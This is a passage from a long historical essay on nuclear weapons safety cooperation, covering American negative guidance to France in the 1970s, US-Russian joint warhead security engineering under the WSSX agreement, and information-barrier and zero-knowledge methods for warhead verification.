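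The talks with France gave the Americans some assurance that French weapons were safe, which publishing an idea could not have done. This assurance depended on French technicians' willingness to discuss their weapons, which is hard to separate from the alliance. The safety talks may also have stayed narrow because French officials who wanted help with their missiles could ask for it through another channel, which most rivals would not have.

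The missile channel covered both safety and performance. Under ground rules agreed in June 1971, the French sent summaries of technical problems and the Americans replied with advice. Foster, by then the Pentagon's research chief, later listed the results. The Americans had helped the French bond propellant to the missile case and deal with faulty gyroscopes, corroding nitrogen tanks and unreliable electrical connectors. They had also discussed the danger that a missile might launch by accident while still in the submarine, which Foster thought was no longer a problem. Preventing an accidental launch is a safety measure by any definition, but fixing the gyroscopes improved military performance. A submarine with a drifting gyroscope has to surface to take a fix on the stars, which makes it easier to find and destroy.

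### "That's the wrong way"

The 1971 rules limited the help to existing missiles, but France soon wanted help with the next generation and its warheads, where American law was much stricter. On August 31, 1973, the French defense minister, Robert Galley, met Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, at Kissinger's office in California. They had prepared a cover story about a diverted plane. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the meeting contains the clearest explanation of negative guidance by people who meant to use it.

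Kissinger said that in some cases the Americans might be unable to hand over information but could "critique what you are doing". He compared it to a seminar. The method would have worked roughly as follows:

1. French scientists develop several possible designs and, if they can, test them.
2. They describe the options to a very small group of Americans. Galley wanted no more than two or three French people involved in any one category.
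3. The Americans do not propose a design. They say that an option is wrong, or needlessly complicated.
4. The French drop that option, work on what remains, and come back with new questions.
5. Senior French officials hide where the advice came from. Galley said they would present it as their own reflections on the year's tests.

Burr compares this to the game of 20 questions, which shows how much the method can convey. If the possibilities are equally likely, a well-chosen yes-or-no question rules out half of them, so twenty answers can identify one possibility out of 2²⁰, or a little over a million. But somebody has to draw up the list of possibilities, and a country that had never designed a warhead would not know what to ask.

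France was well past that stage. At a meeting in September 1973, Galley ranked the choice among three approaches to the primary, the first stage of a thermonuclear warhead, first among France's needs. Two yes-or-no answers would be enough to identify one of the three. Even that little information could be very valuable to a weapons program, because the alternative is to develop and test all three.

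A later episode shows how valuable a bare "yes" can be. The French had given the Pentagon samples of materials for re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they descend through the atmosphere. In 1975 the Pentagon wanted to expose the samples to radiation in an underground nuclear test in Nevada; the next opportunity would be four or five years away. In *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, supported the exposure on condition that nobody told the French about it. They worried because the French needed only "a simple confirmation" that the materials were acceptable. An overenthusiastic member of the Pentagon's staff could give that in a word, and it would be extremely difficult to stop him. The value of such an answer depends less on how much information it contains than on how expensive an experiment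 it makes unnecessary.

### Why officials thought it was lawful

The Atomic Energy Act restricts the communication of Restricted Data to other countries. Kissinger thought that criticizing a French design would not communicate any, because the French would supply the facts and the Americans would only react to them. He and Galley agreed that this would not need congressional approval. When Galley suggested that choosing between two kinds of trigger would not need it either, Foster said, "I don't think so", apparently agreeing.

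James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, was more cautious. In *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Kissinger's deputy, Brent Scowcroft (1973), forwarded notes of what Schlesinger told Galley on September 24. Schlesinger read out the part of the law that let the government give Restricted Data to an ally only if the President found that the risk was reasonable and that the ally was making "substantial and material contributions" to the common defense. This was awkward for France, which had left NATO's military structure in 1966. Schlesinger thought the Non-Proliferation Treaty was a smaller obstacle, though he called its constraints obscure. He concluded that negative guidance would probably avoid the legal problem, but called it "a delicate matter".

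The legal theory was weak, because an American could recognize a bad French trigger only by using what American laboratories had learned about triggers. That knowledge was Restricted Data, and each "no" would reveal a little of it. The theory was also convenient. Kissinger said at the August meeting that 1973 was a bad year to go to Congress and that it would be better to stay within limits that did not require doing so.

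The White House did not hold to the theory for long. The political relationship changed, although the law did not. In 1975 Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* advised President Ford that helping with weapon design would need a formal program and congressional approval. That November his aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt told a French official that help with the trigger was not authorized because it conflicted with the Act, according to a summary of the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975).

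### What France actually received

The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the program in a 1989 article, "The Covert French Connection", after interviewing more than 100 former officials. He reported that the United States had used negative guidance to help France with its warheads. The documents that Burr later published confirm much of Ullman's account, but they are less conclusive than his sources about negative guidance.

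The French asked, and the Americans came close to agreeing. A September 1973 memo for Kissinger, in the Wilson Center's archive, listed negative guidance on the warhead trigger as agreed for mid-October. Soon afterwards Scowcroft wrote that the Defense Department did not want to proceed without a formal presidential decision. Then war broke out in the Middle East, and relations between Washington and Paris became very bad. In March 1974 Walsh reported that nobody had acted on any of the new initiatives. In August 1975 the new French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, was still asking Ford for negative guidance on submarines and multiple warheads, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*.

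Ullman's account is compatible with this. His sources thought that the cooperation was probably most intense under President Carter, after the period that Burr's documents cover. They also admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. Something similar may have been going on by August 1973, when Galley remarked to Foster that the Americans already used "this method" with the French and the British, and Foster said yes. This is thin evidence, because it isn't clear from the State Department transcript which method Galley meant. But if French officials did disguise the advice as their own conclusions, even an open French archive might not settle the matter.

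The evidence on missiles is much firmer. In June 1975 President Ford extended the help to the new generation of French missiles (*Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger*). The help now included basic missile design, guidance, propellants and protection against nuclear effects. Ford also allowed help with missiles that release several warheads, provided it did not teach the French to aim each warhead at a different target. He authorized sharing "basic knowledge" of how materials behave, related to nuclear weapons design, but excluded Restricted Data. The stated purpose was to make French missiles more reliable and less vulnerable.

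The cooperation went beyond safety, and the term "safety" also came to cover more. On the same day, *National Security Decision Memorandum 299*, from Ford's State Department, expanded the nuclear safety talks to include underground testing. This had a good safety reason, since France had exploded weapons in the atmosphere as late as 1974 and Washington wanted to discourage it from doing so again. But governments hold nuclear tests to find out whether their weapons work, so help that makes testing cleaner also helps a weapons program continue, and in this case that help was labeled as safety cooperation.

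How much France gained is uncertain. Donald Rumsfeld estimated in 1976 that American help could save the French up to three to five years and considerable expense in developing sensitive technologies (*Memorandum From Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld to President Ford*). He was arguing for a review of the program, so he had some reason to make the help sound important. Burr told AFP that the French must have seen some benefit because they kept asking for more (Space Daily).

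### What the French case can show about rivals

The French case does not show that safety help inevitably turns into weapons help, because nobody tried very hard to confine the help to safety. American leaders wanted a stronger French force. Kissinger told Galley that the administration was sympathetic to the French program and that its failure would hurt everyone. The limits on the help came from Congress, other agencies' worries and Kissinger's wish to use it as leverage. Negotiators dealing with Moscow would have had a much stronger reason to stop when the questions moved from safety to performance.

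The French case shows that a country must reveal its designs, including the bad ones, to receive negative guidance. Galley offered to show the Americans all of France's atomic data in return for their advice, and called this a sign of great trust in Foster. A rival would have to reveal its designs in the same way. If the Americans told a Soviet engineer that his safety switch would fail in a fire, he would learn something useful, but they would learn how to make a Soviet weapon fail. They could also lie, and the easiest way to sabotage a rival's warhead would be to say "no" to the best option on the list. The rival could find this out only by doing the work that the advice was supposed to save.

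The giver would also have reasons for suspicion. A rival could propose designs it had no intention of building, to see which ones the Americans rejected. Each answer would reveal something about what American laboratories had tried. A careful official could limit the number of questions or clear them in advance, but experts who enjoy the problem are likely to say more than they should. The White House demanded prior approval of agendas for talks with France and still worried about what Pentagon staff might let slip.

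Withholding safety help can also become tempting once it is part of a wider relationship. After a quarrel over energy policy in early 1974, Walsh recommended warning the French that the United States might suspend the safety talks along with the missile program. This makes sense if safety advice is a favor, but much less if the advice is meant to prevent an accident that would endanger everyone. The Americans were not risking much, because they were already satisfied with French safety by then. If a rival's weapons were less safe, a country that carried out the same threat would also endanger itself.

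Publishing a concept avoids nearly all of these difficulties, because neither side has to show the other anything. It works when a country lacks a safety measure mainly because nobody there has thought of it, or because commanders don't believe a serious power would accept it. The coded switch and the two-person rule are both measures of this kind. Publishing helps very little when a country already has the idea but can't make it work. For example, telling Soviet designers that a weak link should fail before the barriers around it would not have told them whether their own weak link would fail in that order.

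Negative guidance can help with that sort of problem if the recipient is already competent enough to propose good options. Its weakness is that it does not separate safety from performance. An expert who can tell a rival that a warhead is not one-point safe also knows a good deal about how it would perform when fired on purpose. The conversation stays on safety only if the recipient, which wants better weapons, limits its questions to safety.

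## Joint engineering with Russia after the Cold War

After the Cold War, engineers from American and Russian weapons laboratories designed and tested equipment together for more than a decade. Negative guidance requires one side to describe its weapon before the other can criticize it. The engineers mostly avoided having to describe their weapons by working on equipment that goes around a warhead, such as containers, seals and alarms.

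### Measuring each other's explosions

The first joint project was meant to help verify a treaty rather than improve safety. In 1974 the two governments had agreed to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but ratification was held up because they could not agree on how to check the size of an explosion. In 1987 weapons scientists from both sides joined the diplomats in Geneva. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they decided that each country would set off one explosion at its own test site while both sides measured it. The first took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second near Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that September.

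An American official put the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million and said its only purpose was to demonstrate the measuring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*. For the other test, the Soviets let the Americans bring their own drilling rig to bore a hole to their exact specifications.

The American method used a coaxial cable running down the hole beside the nuclear device. The explosion progressively destroyed the cable, and a bigger explosion did so faster, so scientists could work out the yield from how quickly the cable shortened. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos at the time, explained the technique in an interview for the Nuclear Museum.

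The Soviet scientists noticed that a cable next to a nuclear device could also pick up electromagnetic interference, which might carry secrets about the device. Evgeny Avrorin, of the weapons laboratory at Snezhinsk, recalled that at first it was hard even to state the worry without disclosing something sensitive. The solution was to filter out the high-frequency part of the signal, which the yield measurement did not need. Avrorin's account appears in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023), which collects the memories of 22 participants from both countries. Most of the inside accounts of the later cooperation also come from these participants. They were proud of the work and sorry that it ended, so their judgments of its value should be discounted somewhat.

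With the filter in place, the Soviets did not have to trust the Americans to ignore the secret part of the signal. This worked only because the secret and the measurement were in different parts of the signal, and one-point safety has no similar separation.

The test treaty came into force in 1990. Two years later the directors of the weapons laboratories exchanged visits. Sandia's director turned down the first invitation as politically risky. The next year the laboratory sent one man to Moscow, and Roger Hagengruber, a Sandia vice president, joked that a senior delegation would follow if the Russians let the man come home.

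### Blankets, railcars and containers

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, warheads in the other republics had to be moved to Russia, and many then had to be dismantled. Congress responded with the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid for help with transporting, storing and dismantling weapons. Viktor Mikhailov, who later asked for the supercomputers, was in Washington that November while the bill was going through Congress. He mainly wanted emergency-response equipment and containers for plutonium.

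Much of the early equipment would have suited any dangerous cargo. A photograph in the James Martin Center's history of the warhead work shows Sandia's engineers at a firing range in May 1992, pointing out to a Russian delegation where a Kevlar armored blanket had stopped a bullet. The blanket works the same way whatever it covers, so nobody had to discuss the warhead. The Americans also delivered railcars and tools for emergency teams. German Smirnov, the chief designer at a Moscow weapons institute, said these deliveries sped up the destruction of surplus weapons.

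Work on containers revealed slightly more. The Americans set out to develop one that would keep a pit, the plutonium core of a warhead, safe in a crash or fire. They had to ask how big Russian pits were and how much heat they gave off, which Jerry Freedman of Sandia called delicate issues. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already set criteria for such containers, so the engineers could design to a public standard and then settle a few figures about the contents. By December 1992 they were reviewing the first impact and fire tests.

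In *On International Cooperation in Nuclear Weapons Safety*, Afanasiev reports that about 28,000 AT-400R containers went to Russia in 1996 for a new plutonium storage facility. He says his own laboratory at Sarov designed them and the American side manufactured them, whereas Freedman remembers that developing the container was Sandia's job. Each side may have worked on a different version.

Material protection, control and accounting was a separate effort that used fences, radiation detectors and inventory records to protect and track plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside weapons. It started early and grew quickly. When the governments renewed its legal basis in *Cooperation in the Area of Nuclear Material Physical Protection, Control and Accounting* (1999), they noted its "considerable growth". Olga Vorontsova of the Sarov laboratory recalled that before the warhead workshops began,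 the work with the Americans had been fairly narrow, consisting of fences and high-energy-density physics, the study of matter at extreme pressures and temperatures.

In practice, the programs were not clearly separated. Smirnov's institute, the All-Russian Research Institute of Automatics (VNIIA), did not sort its projects by the agreement they fell under and regarded them all as work with the American laboratories. Rodion Voznyuk of Snezhinsk admitted that scientists disguised some laboratory projects as Nunn-Lugar projects because the laboratories had no money of their own to fund the work. This makes it hard to say which program produced which result.

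### An agreement to talk about warheads

In December 1992, on the sidelines of a meeting about the plutonium store, Russian experts asked to talk privately about dismantling warheads. They said the work was on schedule, but some problems might slow it down and American advice could help. Paul White of Los Alamos passed the request to Washington and got no reply.

The laboratories then started without a treaty. Hagengruber set aside $1 million, and the State Department allowed joint seminars. By the end of September 1993 there were 40 projects with Russian colleagues, totaling $500,000. This was tiny by the standards of either country's weapons program, but several hundred Russian specialists had by then dealt with Americans. At the seminars, security officers also saw that the scientists could talk for days without breaking the rules.

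Formal negotiations took three short rounds in 1994. The two governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX) agreement that December, and it came into force in June 1995. The text, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), covered three subjects:

- safety and security while warheads are being dismantled;
- protection of warheads and their components "through external means";
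- assessment of what open publications reveal about warhead design, and criteria for what to publish.

The last subject looks odd in a safety agreement. It meant that the two rivals would work together to keep weapon secrets from everyone else. Both had an interest in doing so, and they could do it without telling each other anything new.

The agreement allowed the exchange of only unclassified information. A country could still mark a document as sensitive, and the other then had to protect it, limit the number of readers and keep it from third parties. Vorontsova described three categories in practice: information the two sides could never exchange, information that could pass only between American and Russian specialists, and information that could go to anyone. WSSX was mostly for the second category. Without the rules for sensitive documents, laboratories would have had to treat much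 useful safety knowledge as either public or forbidden.

A steering committee approved the program by consensus. Its members came from the American Departments of Energy and Defense and from Russia's ministries of atomic energy and defense. A smaller coordinating group, which also needed consensus, prepared the proposals. Any one of the four agencies could therefore block a project. The process was slow, but it meant a suspicious official in the Russian Defense Ministry did not have to rely on a physicist's judgment about what was harmless.

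The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-47* (1996) barred Americans from improving Russian weapons or helping to design them, and from doing anything that would endanger American weapons or increase the risk of proliferation. It also listed a better understanding of Russia's weapons program among the purposes of the cooperation, and ordered that everything the Americans learned go to the relevant agencies. A Russian security officer would therefore have been right to suspect that the exchange was partly an intelligence operation, and American officers presumably suspected the same of the Russians.

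The ban on design work stopped the most direct help to weapons programs but allowed some indirect help. The directive approved joint studies of high explosives, material aging and the behavior of matter under extreme conditions, all of which interest warhead designers. Lev Ryabev, the deputy minister who led the Russian side, said the joint science gave no practical solutions for warheads. But he said it did benefit the weapons programs by deepening the understanding of the Russian scientists who maintained the arsenal.

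### What the scientists discussed and avoided

Three working groups divided the subject. Los Alamos and Sarov led on dismantlement, Sandia and VNIIA on protecting warheads from outside, and Livermore and Snezhinsk on sensitive information and emergencies. Smirnov, who co-chaired the group on outside protection, said it progressed more easily because its topics were the least sensitive.

The Russians had first asked about dismantlement, but work on that topic went slowly. The first formal exchange that directly addressed their concerns took place in Sarov in June 2000, seven and a half years after the request. It was also the only workshop on dismantlement safety, which White attributed to the topic's sensitivity.

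At that workshop, Livermore's specialists explained how they used a solvent, dimethyl sulfoxide, to dissolve explosive off American warhead components. When technicians take an old warhead apart, the explosive sometimes sticks to the parts next to it, and prying it off is dangerous. A Russian specialist said that the United States "has given us a gift" by sharing the technique.

The advice about the solvent concerned the inside of a nuclear weapon, but the Russians could use it without describing one, because they could test the solvent at home on their own explosives. The Americans revealed something about how they dismantled weapons, but nothing that would obviously help anyone build a better warhead or defeat an existing one. How deep a measure sits in the weapon is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to separability. It also matters whether the recipient can test the advice in private.

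The scientists avoided work that required details of a particular weapon. When the Americans invited Arkady Brish, a veteran Soviet weapons designer, to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him to explain the broad approach and leave out the details. Photographs in the James Martin Center's *WSSX* show engineers at Snezhinsk demonstrating how to find and remove explosive components on a model assembly. Voznyuk also wanted to work on computer models of dismantlement, but the authorities refused.

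### TOBOS and the monitoring of warhead containers

The biggest joint engineering project was a system for monitoring warheads in storage and in transit. It began in 1998 as the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System (AMIS) and grew into TOBOS, a Russian abbreviation for "technologies for ensuring the safety of dangerous systems". Russia had a new reason to want it, the threat of insider terrorism, which Vorontsova said had been unthinkable in the Soviet Union but no longer was by the 1990s.

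*Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility* (Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets) describes a test site in Moscow that VNIIA opened with Sandia's support in December 1999. The site was an unclassified imitation of a Russian military warhead store. In a demonstration, a truck brought in a container and a crane lifted it off. Staff inspected the container in a reception room, attached a monitoring device to it and entered it in the inventory. They then moved it to a vault and docked it at an assigned place. The device regularly reported whether the container was secure and still present to a control room in the building and to VNIIA's main laboratory, about 15 kilometers away.

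The system monitored the container, so its designers could build it without knowing how the warhead worked. They had to understand how a storage site operates, though, because guards will switch off an alarm that interferes with normal work. The mock-up let American engineers see a plausible version of Russian procedures without visiting a real storage site or learning where one was. Defense Ministry officers could visit the mock-up and tell the engineers what would not work in the field.

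VNIIA and other Russian institutes developed AMIS with Russian companies, although Sandia was developing a similar device, the T-1. Buying the American device might have been quicker. The Russians in Hecker's roundtable did not explain why they wanted their own, but it was probably because a transmitter attached to a warhead container reveals where the warhead is and when it moves. If Americans had built it, Russian officers would have had to make sure that it sent data to no one else and that no one at Sandia could turn it off. Pakistani officers later had similar worries about American devices.

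The two laboratories therefore swapped equipment for testing. Sandia sent a T-1 to Moscow, where VNIIA tested it, and VNIIA sent an AMIS to Sandia. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said the results proved that both systems worked and did much the same thing. The exchange in effect gave the Russians a second opinion from experts who had faced the same problem. The Americans contributed support for the test site, a rival design for comparison and experience in finding faults.

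A test like this lets each side learn whether the equipment works without giving away much. An engineer does not need to see the software to drop a sensor, heat it, cut its power or try to open the container without setting off the alarm. He also does not need to know how many false alarms the device gives in service, or which weaknesses its makers already know about. A laboratory has most reason to withhold these details, since they would help someone defeat the system. The public accounts do not list what each side held back.

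The next step was to get the system to the people who guarded the weapons. The 12th Main Directorate of the Russian Defense Ministry, which looks after Russia's warheads, offered a research center in the north of St. Petersburg, where engineers tested versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. Sviridov believed this was the only WSSX project in which both countries' laboratories and military agencies took an active part. He said that after it ended, work to install some of the technologies continued at Defense Ministry facilities.

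That last statement is the main public evidence that TOBOS made real Russian warheads more secure, and it comes from one of the system's developers, who did not say how many sites received the equipment. The Americans could not easily check his account, because Russia had accepted help with guarding its warheads on terms that kept them away from the warheads. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observed that the monitoring arrangements between the two countries covered parts of their weapons complexes but conspicuously left out warhead facilities.

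### What the money bought, and what it may have freed

The participants counted projects more often than results. After the September 2001 attacks, the laboratories carried out more than 36 counterterrorism projects under WSSX. Snezhinsk alone took part in nearly 50 of the projects that the agreement's renewal in 2000 made possible. Engineers at Sarov designed padlock seals that show whether someone has opened a container, and obtained 12 Russian patents on them. They also made a protective sheet and tested it against an oxygen torch, an arc cutter, drills and bullets. In addition, they built a portable shelter to contain the debris if the explosive in a damaged warhead went off with the force of up to 100 kilograms of TNT.

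These numbers show that the laboratories were busy and that some of their work produced usable equipment, but not how many thefts or accidents the work prevented. The 28,000 containers are the most convincing figure, because plutonium is safer in a container that resists fire and impact.

American critics argued that aid of this kind subsidized the Russian military. If the United States paid for a container or an alarm, Russia could spend the money it saved on new missiles. The standard reply is that the aid consisted largely of goods and services that were no use for building missiles. This does not answer the objection, which was about how Russia would spend the money it saved.

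A better reply is that aid frees money only if the recipient would otherwise have paid for the same thing, and Russia apparently would not have. Vorontsova said that both sides had expected Russia to share the costs of WSSX, but that it could not afford to in the 1990s, although Sarov did pay for some projects itself. If the choice was between American containers and no new containers, the aid released little money for missiles. This reply is weaker for later aid. By the early 2000s VNIIA's finances had improved, and its director, Yuri Barmakov, said its interest had moved from the contracts to the science. A richer Russia could have bought more of its own security equipment, so aid was more likely to free money for other uses.

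The cooperation also helped the Russian arsenal, partly by design, by keeping weapons scientists at work. The 1996 directive was meant to sustain the competence of the people responsible for both countries' stockpiles. At a meeting in London in December 1995, Freedman asked Ryabev what worried him most about maintaining Russia's warheads without nuclear tests. Ryabev answered, "People." Warheads change slightly as they age, and he feared that scientists who had never designed or tested one would not recognize which changes mattered.

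Those scientists kept Russia's weapons safe as well as reliable, and unemployed designers could sell what they knew. While Russian specialists were visiting the United States, their embassy faxed them a news report that several Russian weapons scientists had been taken off a plane, apparently bound for North Korea. The visitors' leader, Rady Ilkaev, replied that at least it wasn't any of them. The Clinton administration in effect accepted a somewhat more dependable Russian arsenal in return for keeping competent people in charge of it. That was probably a good trade in the 1990s, when Russia was weak and cooperative, but the case for it depends a good deal on those conditions.

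### How the cooperation ended

When the governments renewed WSSX in 2000, they added what White called a deliberately ambiguous statement about cooperation on dismantlement. This opened the way to work on transparency, meaning ways to show the other country that a warhead had been taken apart. The work drew more money, more American laboratories and more federal oversight. It also moved closer to the weapons themselves, because methods for proving that an object is a warhead are harder to discuss in general terms than methods for guarding a container.

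In 2003 Russian officials told Voznyuk's laboratory not to sign new contracts, and in 2005 the two governments let WSSX lapse. They kept arguing about American proposals on intellectual property and liability. The 1994 agreement had covered liability for advice in a single sentence, which barred the recipient from suing if the information caused damage. That provision probably suited an exchange of papers better than contracts for building equipment. Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished the remaining work by 2009.

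The participants disagreed about the cause. Several Americans thought they had overloaded a narrow safety program with arms control. Hagengruber blamed naive government involvement and profit-seeking companies for hardening the attitude of Russia's security service. Vorontsova agreed that the boundaries had blurred, but thought WSSX had achieved what it set out to do in the 1990s. The complaint about arms control fits the evidence fairly well, since the trouble grew as the topics moved from containers to the identity of warheads. But Russia was also becoming richer and more guarded in the same years, and even a program confined to blankets and seals might have ended.

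Nunn-Lugar lasted longer, expiring in June 2013. Russia had moved to leave it in August 2012, complaining that it gave the Americans too much access to military secrets, treated Russia as a charity case and handled liability unfairly (Digges, 2013). Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the program's successor put the remaining joint work under an arrangement that had until then covered help with spent fuel and radioactive waste. The Moscow Times (2013) quoted an expert who called the new deal a sign that the two countries wanted better relations.

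In 2013, officials from both countries celebrated the 25th anniversary of the Joint Verification Experiment in Nevada. The 30th anniversary, in 2018, met with "official silence on both sides", according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*. The scientists at Snezhinsk still wrote to Hecker that they hoped the cooperation would resume. By 2023, McDonnell judged the near-term prospects for nuclear cooperation with Russia very dim. In October 2025, Russia's parliament voted to leave a 25-year-old agreement under which both countries were to reduce their surplus weapons plutonium, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up* (2025). As of late 2026, the two countries' laboratories have no publicly known program of joint warhead safety work.

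The equipment and written procedures would be fairly easy to revive. White and David Nokes, who ran Sandia's first projects with the Russians, were more worried about the people. Many of those who knew how to hold these conversations have retired or died, and without WSSX, younger specialists on the two sides have had no opportunity to meet.

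## Confirming a fact about a warhead without revealing its design

Russia became more wary of WSSX as the work moved from protecting containers to proving what was inside them. Engineers have since developed several ways to prove what a container holds without showing an inspector the weapon. These methods let a state check a rival's claim, but they do not give the rival a lock, a safer explosive or any other safety device.

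These machines still matter for safety help, because a machine that checked one agreed fact about a sealed container could in principle show the state giving help that its help had worked, without revealing the design of the recipient's warhead. But the existing machines were designed for disarmament, so they test whether a container holds weapons plutonium or whether two warheads are the same, not whether a warhead has a PAL or is one-point safe.

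Disarmament inspectors need to be sure that the host country has not dismantled a mock-up and hidden the real warhead, as *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) explains. They also must not learn what the warhead is made of. Nuclear states fear that revealing this would weaken their deterrent, and many people argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it.

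### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and reports only an agreed result. The filter in the Joint Verification Experiment removed the secret part of a signal, whereas a barrier collects the secret and keeps it inside the machine. The AVNG, a barrier that Russian engineers built at Sarov, works roughly like this:

1. The host loads a sealed container into a shielded room and closes the doors.
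2. Detectors record the neutrons and gamma rays coming from the container. From these a computer can calculate how much plutonium it holds and which isotopes are present, which may be secret.
3. The computer compares the results with agreed thresholds. It checks whether there is any plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms, and whether there is less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239, which is typical of weapons material.
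4. A panel outside shows a red or green light for each test. A simpler barrier could combine them into a single light.

The inspector must not be able to change the thresholds freely. An inspector who could reset the mass threshold between measurements could halve the range of possible masses each time. Starting from a range of 8 kilograms, ten measurements would give the mass to within 8 grams.

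Fixed thresholds have a different weakness, because the host knows exactly what they will miss. If an item contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, the host could secretly remove almost half and still get a green light. The alternative is to compare the item with a template, a detailed measurement of a reference warhead. This comparison is much harder to cheat, but the inspector needs some reason to believe that the reference warhead is real.

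### Who gets to check the machine

The host must check that no secret leaves the machine, and the inspector must check that the host hasn't rigged its indicator lights. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication".

These checks conflict because each side would like to be the last to handle the machine. The host will probably keep it between inspections and so have time to tamper with it. The inspector could take it apart to look for tampering, but no host would allow that after the machine had measured a real warhead. Even a full inspection might miss tampering. Digital barriers are likely to contain chips with millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information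 Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026).

When secrecy and authentication conflict, secrecy usually takes priority. Thron, MacArthur and their American and Russian colleagues state in *AVNG Authentication Features* that the host must first be satisfied that nothing classified will get out. They expected authentication to come from many partial checks, none of which gives complete confidence.

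*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes a newer check for tampering, which runs a detector through many different settings. The researchers tried it with a weak cesium source and an ordinary computer, though they thought a real inspection was unlikely to use such a computer.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the machine at Sarov

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries would put plutonium from weapons permanently under IAEA monitoring, even while it was still in secret forms such as pits. Thomas Shea, who headed the IAEA office for the project, describes the choices they made in *The Trilateral Initiative*.

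The participants considered having inspectors confirm that an item was a warhead of a particular model. This raised far greater security concerns than checking for plutonium, so they chose to confirm only that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium. A green light would show that the plutonium was under monitoring, but not that it came from a dismantled warhead. The participants also looked for a measurement that could not pick up any secrets, but found none and settled on information barriers.

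By November 2001 the two governments were close to a model agreement. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested, and in 2002 the parties closed the project. In a later conference abstract Shea wrote that they had decided to "call it a success, and walk away". *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from the Vienna research center VCDNP, reports that the lawyer Laura Rockwood similarly said the project had shown that the IAEA could verify classified material without seeing sensitive information.

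An American demonstration for a Russian delegation provided some evidence for this. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* reports that the barrier measured a classified plutonium item, and *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that it shut down when someone tried to breach it. But Russian engineers did not finish assembling the AVNG until 2009, seven years after the initiative had ended.

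That June they demonstrated it to American observers, who had to sit in a conference room outside the secure area. According to *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, the Americans followed the work by telephone each morning and watched a video of it each afternoon. To make sure the video was not an old recording, they asked the operators to "smile and wave at the camera" and handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, to look for in the video.

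The test plutonium was in modified AT-400R containers, the type developed in the earlier joint safety work. Grooves in the side marked the contents as unclassified, which let the machine run in an open mode and display its full readings. The computer that took the measurements had no information about which mode was in use, so it was harder to program the machine to give correct results in tests and false ones on secret items. Near the end, the operators filled in a groove, so the machine treated the container as secret and showed only the lights.

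The lights were correct every time. A 3.5-kilogram source, for example, produced three green lights. But the list of measurements does not include the most difficult of the four plutonium sources, which weighed 2 kilograms and had an isotope ratio of 0.10. Both values are on the thresholds, so a small error could easily change the color of a light.

In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) drew lessons from the project for the Livermore weapons laboratory and concluded that adversaries can design such a machine together, although it takes a great deal of work. The two teams met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly calls, but the project lasted so long that many of their members changed. How thoroughly an inspector needs to authenticate a machine was still a research question.

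### Britain and Norway

Britain and Norway began work on a barrier in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, so the two countries had to design the whole device without discussing anything that could help someone build a weapon. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a portable, battery-powered device built from standard commercial parts. The device tests only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold.

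The partners tested it in autumn 2012 at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, on plutonium samples weighing hundreds of grams. They improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. They also wrote the software in both the programming language Ada and assembly code, which is closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version was easier to authenticate.

The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The partners called it a research tool, and they had not worked out how to interpret its results for an unknown item at a working weapons site.

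An exercise in 2010 had already shown why the setting matters. Norwegian inspectors visited a British weapons establishment that stood in for a fictional nuclear state, "Torland". The hosts would not provide building plans or discuss how the containers were made, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the seals and the detector would work, or whether the hosts could fool the measurement. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantlement process.

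A British-American exercise in 2010 and 2011 caused friction over authentication. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors had not expected having to justify some of their checks to the hosts.

### Zero-knowledge verification

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers developed these proofs for mathematical statements. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston adapted the idea to warheads, first in 2012 and then in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). They wanted a machine that never records the secret and so needs no barrier to protect it.

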